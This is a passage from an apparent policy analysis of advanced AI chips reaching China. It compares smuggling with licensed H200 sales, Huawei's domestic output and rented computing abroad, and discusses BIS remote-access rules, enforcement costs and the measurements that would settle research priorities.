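| 25% | ChinaTalk, chips inside China | 5.0 months | 1.9 months |
| 33% | Epoch's median | 7.0 months | 2.7 months |
| 58% | High end of Epoch's interval | 15 months | 5.8 months |

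Someone who thinks smuggling is overrated can point to the right-hand column. The usual reply is that efficiency gains also help whoever has more chips. If American developers have ten chips for every three in China, and enforcement takes away one of the three, the American advantage rises from 3.3:1 to 5:1. If both sides then learn to use their chips three times as efficiently, the advantage is still 5:1.

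Both calculations are correct. The delay matters if the concern is when a Chinese developer can first build a model with some dangerous ability, and the ratio matters if the concern is how many copies of a model each country can run, for example to find software flaws or do research. Fewer chips may also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need chips for experiments, and the delay would then be longer than the right-hand column shows.

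These figures assume enforcement had worked perfectly from the beginning, but an inspector hired today can stop only future shipments. If China's stock doubles in a year and smuggled chips are 10% of the new supply, stopping all of them leaves the stock 5% smaller at the end of the year, which delays its growth by less than a month. If they are a third of the new supply, the stock is 17% smaller and the delay is about three months. So when deciding what to work on now, the smuggled share of new supply is more useful than the smuggled share of the total stock.

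### Licensed H200s

China could also replace smuggled chips with legal ones. Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 show that BIS approved 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that these approvals came from 21 applications and covered about a quarter of the 3,444,160 chips requested. The approved buyers ranged from large AI developers to the ride-hailing company DiDi, which could buy nearly 100,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD combined, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

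An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, and AMD's MI325X has 1.32 times as much, so the approved chips total 0.88 million to 1.16 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Even the low figure is a third higher than Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. If China had received the approved chips, stopping smuggling would have mattered much less.

However, the records marked the approved orders as not shipped, and HeadTopics reports that Kessler spoke of very few deliveries in July. Nvidia did earn $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) describes this as revenue from licensed sales. At $25,000 to $31,250 per chip, that revenue would pay for about 77,000 to 96,000 chips,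 roughly a tenth of the number approved.

That revenue is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s said to be waiting in Hong Kong in November, which would be worth $15 billion at $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales to China, or the count is too high. That many H200s would have almost as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for the whole smuggled stock. If the chips are there, Beijing could offset about three years of perfect enforcement by letting them through customs, assuming that smuggling would otherwise continue at the 180,000 H100e a year that Grunewald's forecast implies.

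### Huawei's output

ChinaTalk attributes 904,000 H100e to Chinese-made chips. Huawei, China's largest domestic supplier, accounts for about 700,000 of these, delivered in about 1.25 million chips that average 0.56 H100e each. At that average, the 572,000 chips that Tiahrt reports in Townhall for the first half of 2026 would come to about 320,000 H100e, two thirds of what Epoch estimates smugglers brought in during all of 2025.

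But Huawei would have made those chips anyway. To replace smuggled chips with an extra 480,000 H100e, it would need to make about 860,000 more chips of the same average performance. If Huawei already sells everything it can manufacture, as its rapid growth suggests, China's loss of smuggled chips would raise Huawei's prices long before it raised Huawei's output.

The quality gap also limits how far Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's. Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. A developer can use several weaker chips instead of one strong one, but it then has to buy more networking equipment and electricity and split its work among more machines.

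### Rented computing power abroad

Remote access was the largest substitute before November 2026. ChinaTalk's median estimate for it is about 1 million H100e, more than twice its estimate for smuggling, and renting was legal on the industry's reading of the rules. ChinaTalk seems too pessimistic about how much of this capacity Chinese developers could use for large-scale training. It cites the delay in sending data over long distances, but a developer can copy its data to the foreign data centre once and train there, as the Chinese engineers who flew hard drives to Malaysia planned to do. China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad are probably a greater obstacle.

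The new Commerce rule could remove most of this supply, because its threshold of about 750 H100s is far below the size of a large AI cluster. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. It therefore also covers ByteDance and Oracle's cluster in Johor, which ChinaTalk calls the biggest variable in its estimate. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator who brings in chips for an American customer needs a new authorisation before renting them to a Chinese one.

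One important exception covers computing power that a data centre provides only for running commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. Such systems are central to ByteDance's business. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. But the same chips can usually train a language model, so someone has to check how they are being used.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge either. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for all of it. The Remote Access Security Act would remove this doubt by authorising BIS to license remote access and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and two Republicans and two Democrats lead the Senate version. CBS News reports that Nvidia now backs legislation to give the remote-access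 rules explicit authority. But the act is not one of the three chip bills in the defence package, and it will expire with this Congress in early January unless the Senate acts first.

Closing off remote access would make smuggling more important. Suppose that half of the million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate became unavailable to rent in February. Some of the affected companies would look for chips on the black market, and some data centres in Malaysia, no longer able to rent servers to their best customers, might be tempted to sell them to smugglers. While renting is easy, enforcement against smuggling also achieves less, because a developer that loses its supplier in Shenzhen can rent in Johor. Research on either route therefore depends on knowing what is happening on the other.

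HeadTopics reports that BIS refused requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, a sign of how large the displaced demand could be. If the report is right, the two companies wanted to add more computing power in those countries than ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies were renting abroad.

### Whether enforcement can cut the flow affordably

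The direct cost of enforcement is small compared with the value of the chips. The White House wants to raise BIS's enforcement budget by $179 million between 2026 and 2027. If BIS spent the whole increase on AI chips and stopped 10% of the amount smuggled in 2025, or 48,000 H100e, it would spend about $3,700 per H100e stopped. One H100e costs about $18,000, based on the price in the Super Micro case and Epoch's mix of chips for 2025. Enforcement also has drawbacks that are harder to measure, including delayed deliveries to honest buyers and friction with governments in Southeast Asia.

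It is less certain that the money would reduce smuggling. Two alleged schemes account for 89% of the computing power in Epoch's known cases, so removing a few large operators could reduce smuggling sharply, though not for long if new front companies replaced them within months. Epoch thinks the recent disruption of major operations may have reduced diversion, but it has no measurements after 2025. Successful enforcement would also raise black-market prices, which would increase the reward for anyone willing to take the risk.

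### Verifying an agreement on AI

Some reasons for studying smuggling do not depend on China's share. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the inspection and location tools built for export controls could later verify international agreements on AI. Export controls would let governments test the tools before relying on them. Smuggling also makes a future agreement harder to verify, because smuggled chips are hard to trace or reclaim. Epoch compares its median estimate of smuggled computing power to the total held by xAI, a leading American developer, at the end of 2025. If China left that many chips out of its declared inventory, it could run a major AI project outside the agreement.

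This is a good reason to prefer work that would be useful under an agreement, such as a registry of chips, random sampling and audits of rented capacity. A signal check that only shows a chip is not in China would be less useful, because China would be a party to the agreement and could lawfully own chips. Inspectors would also need to identify Huawei's chips, which no American company can vouch for, and to find out what the chips were computing.

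Using the tools against China first could also make Beijing less willing to accept them later. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about location features. Chinese officials may be more comfortable with a method that their own engineers helped design and that applies equally to US data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason to track chips. They want to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states, and they compare chips to the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. A few thousand chips could be a large gain for a small group, though they would barely change China's total. Researchers with this concern should pay more attention to small resellers and to destinations other than China.

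### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Tiahrt argues that export controls gave Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips and a market to sell them in. Stopping smuggling could add to this effect. At $31,250 per chip, the 280,000 chips that Epoch estimates were smuggled in 2025 would have cost about $8.8 billion before the smugglers' markup. If Chinese buyers spent even part of that on Huawei's products, Huawei would have more money for research and more customers writing software for its chips.

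Extra demand helps Huawei if it has unused factories, but much less if it can't get enough advanced manufacturing capacity. China already wanted its own chip industry before the United States tightened its export rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the controls as partly an attempt to slow China's existing push for self-sufficiency. Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's chips can also explain part of Huawei's recent growth.

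This argument is stronger against export controls in general than against work on smuggling. Anyone who thinks American chips in China slow down Huawei should favor licensing more of them, since licensed sales also earn revenue for American companies and leave records.

### The measurements that would change the ranking

On the present evidence, remote access deserves somewhat more research than smuggling. Remote access probably supplied more computing power, the rule against it is new and legally uncertain, and fewer people have tried to measure it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Smuggling still deserves a good deal of research, especially on methods that also help with remote access, but another simulation based on the same newspaper reports would add little.

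Several measurements could reverse this order. The most useful would be the share of missing chips in a random sample of exports, which would replace the guess about the detection rate. If that share implied that smugglers had moved 50,000 chips rather than half a million, even perfect enforcement would gain only a few weeks. An estimate above Epoch's median would put smuggling ahead of every other source of advanced American chips in China.

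Researchers also need to know who runs the smuggled chips. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how many of them are usable in large clusters, since Nvidia would not help to repair them. Ten thousand chips in one data centre can train a much larger model than the same number scattered among hundreds of universities and small companies. If most of the smuggled chips were scattered, they would matter less for the most advanced models than their one-third share of China's stock suggests.

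The February deadline offers a natural experiment on whether Chinese customers switch from renting chips abroad to buying smuggled ones. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If power use falls at sites with many Chinese customers while chip sales in Shenzhen rise, demand is moving from renting to smuggling, and smuggling should get higher research priority. Chinese customs data on H200 imports would show whether licensed chips are meeting that demand instead.

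Black-market prices are probably the cheapest of these measurements to collect. Regularly comparing what sellers in Shenzhen charge for an H200 or B200 with the price in Singapore would show how scarce the chips are. If the markup rises after a large arrest and stays high, enforcement has reduced supply faster than buyers could find substitutes. If it returns to its earlier level within a few weeks, either other smugglers have taken over or the buyers have gone elsewhere. A few Chinese-speaking researchers could gather these prices every week for much less than the $485,000 a year that one more BIS agent costs.
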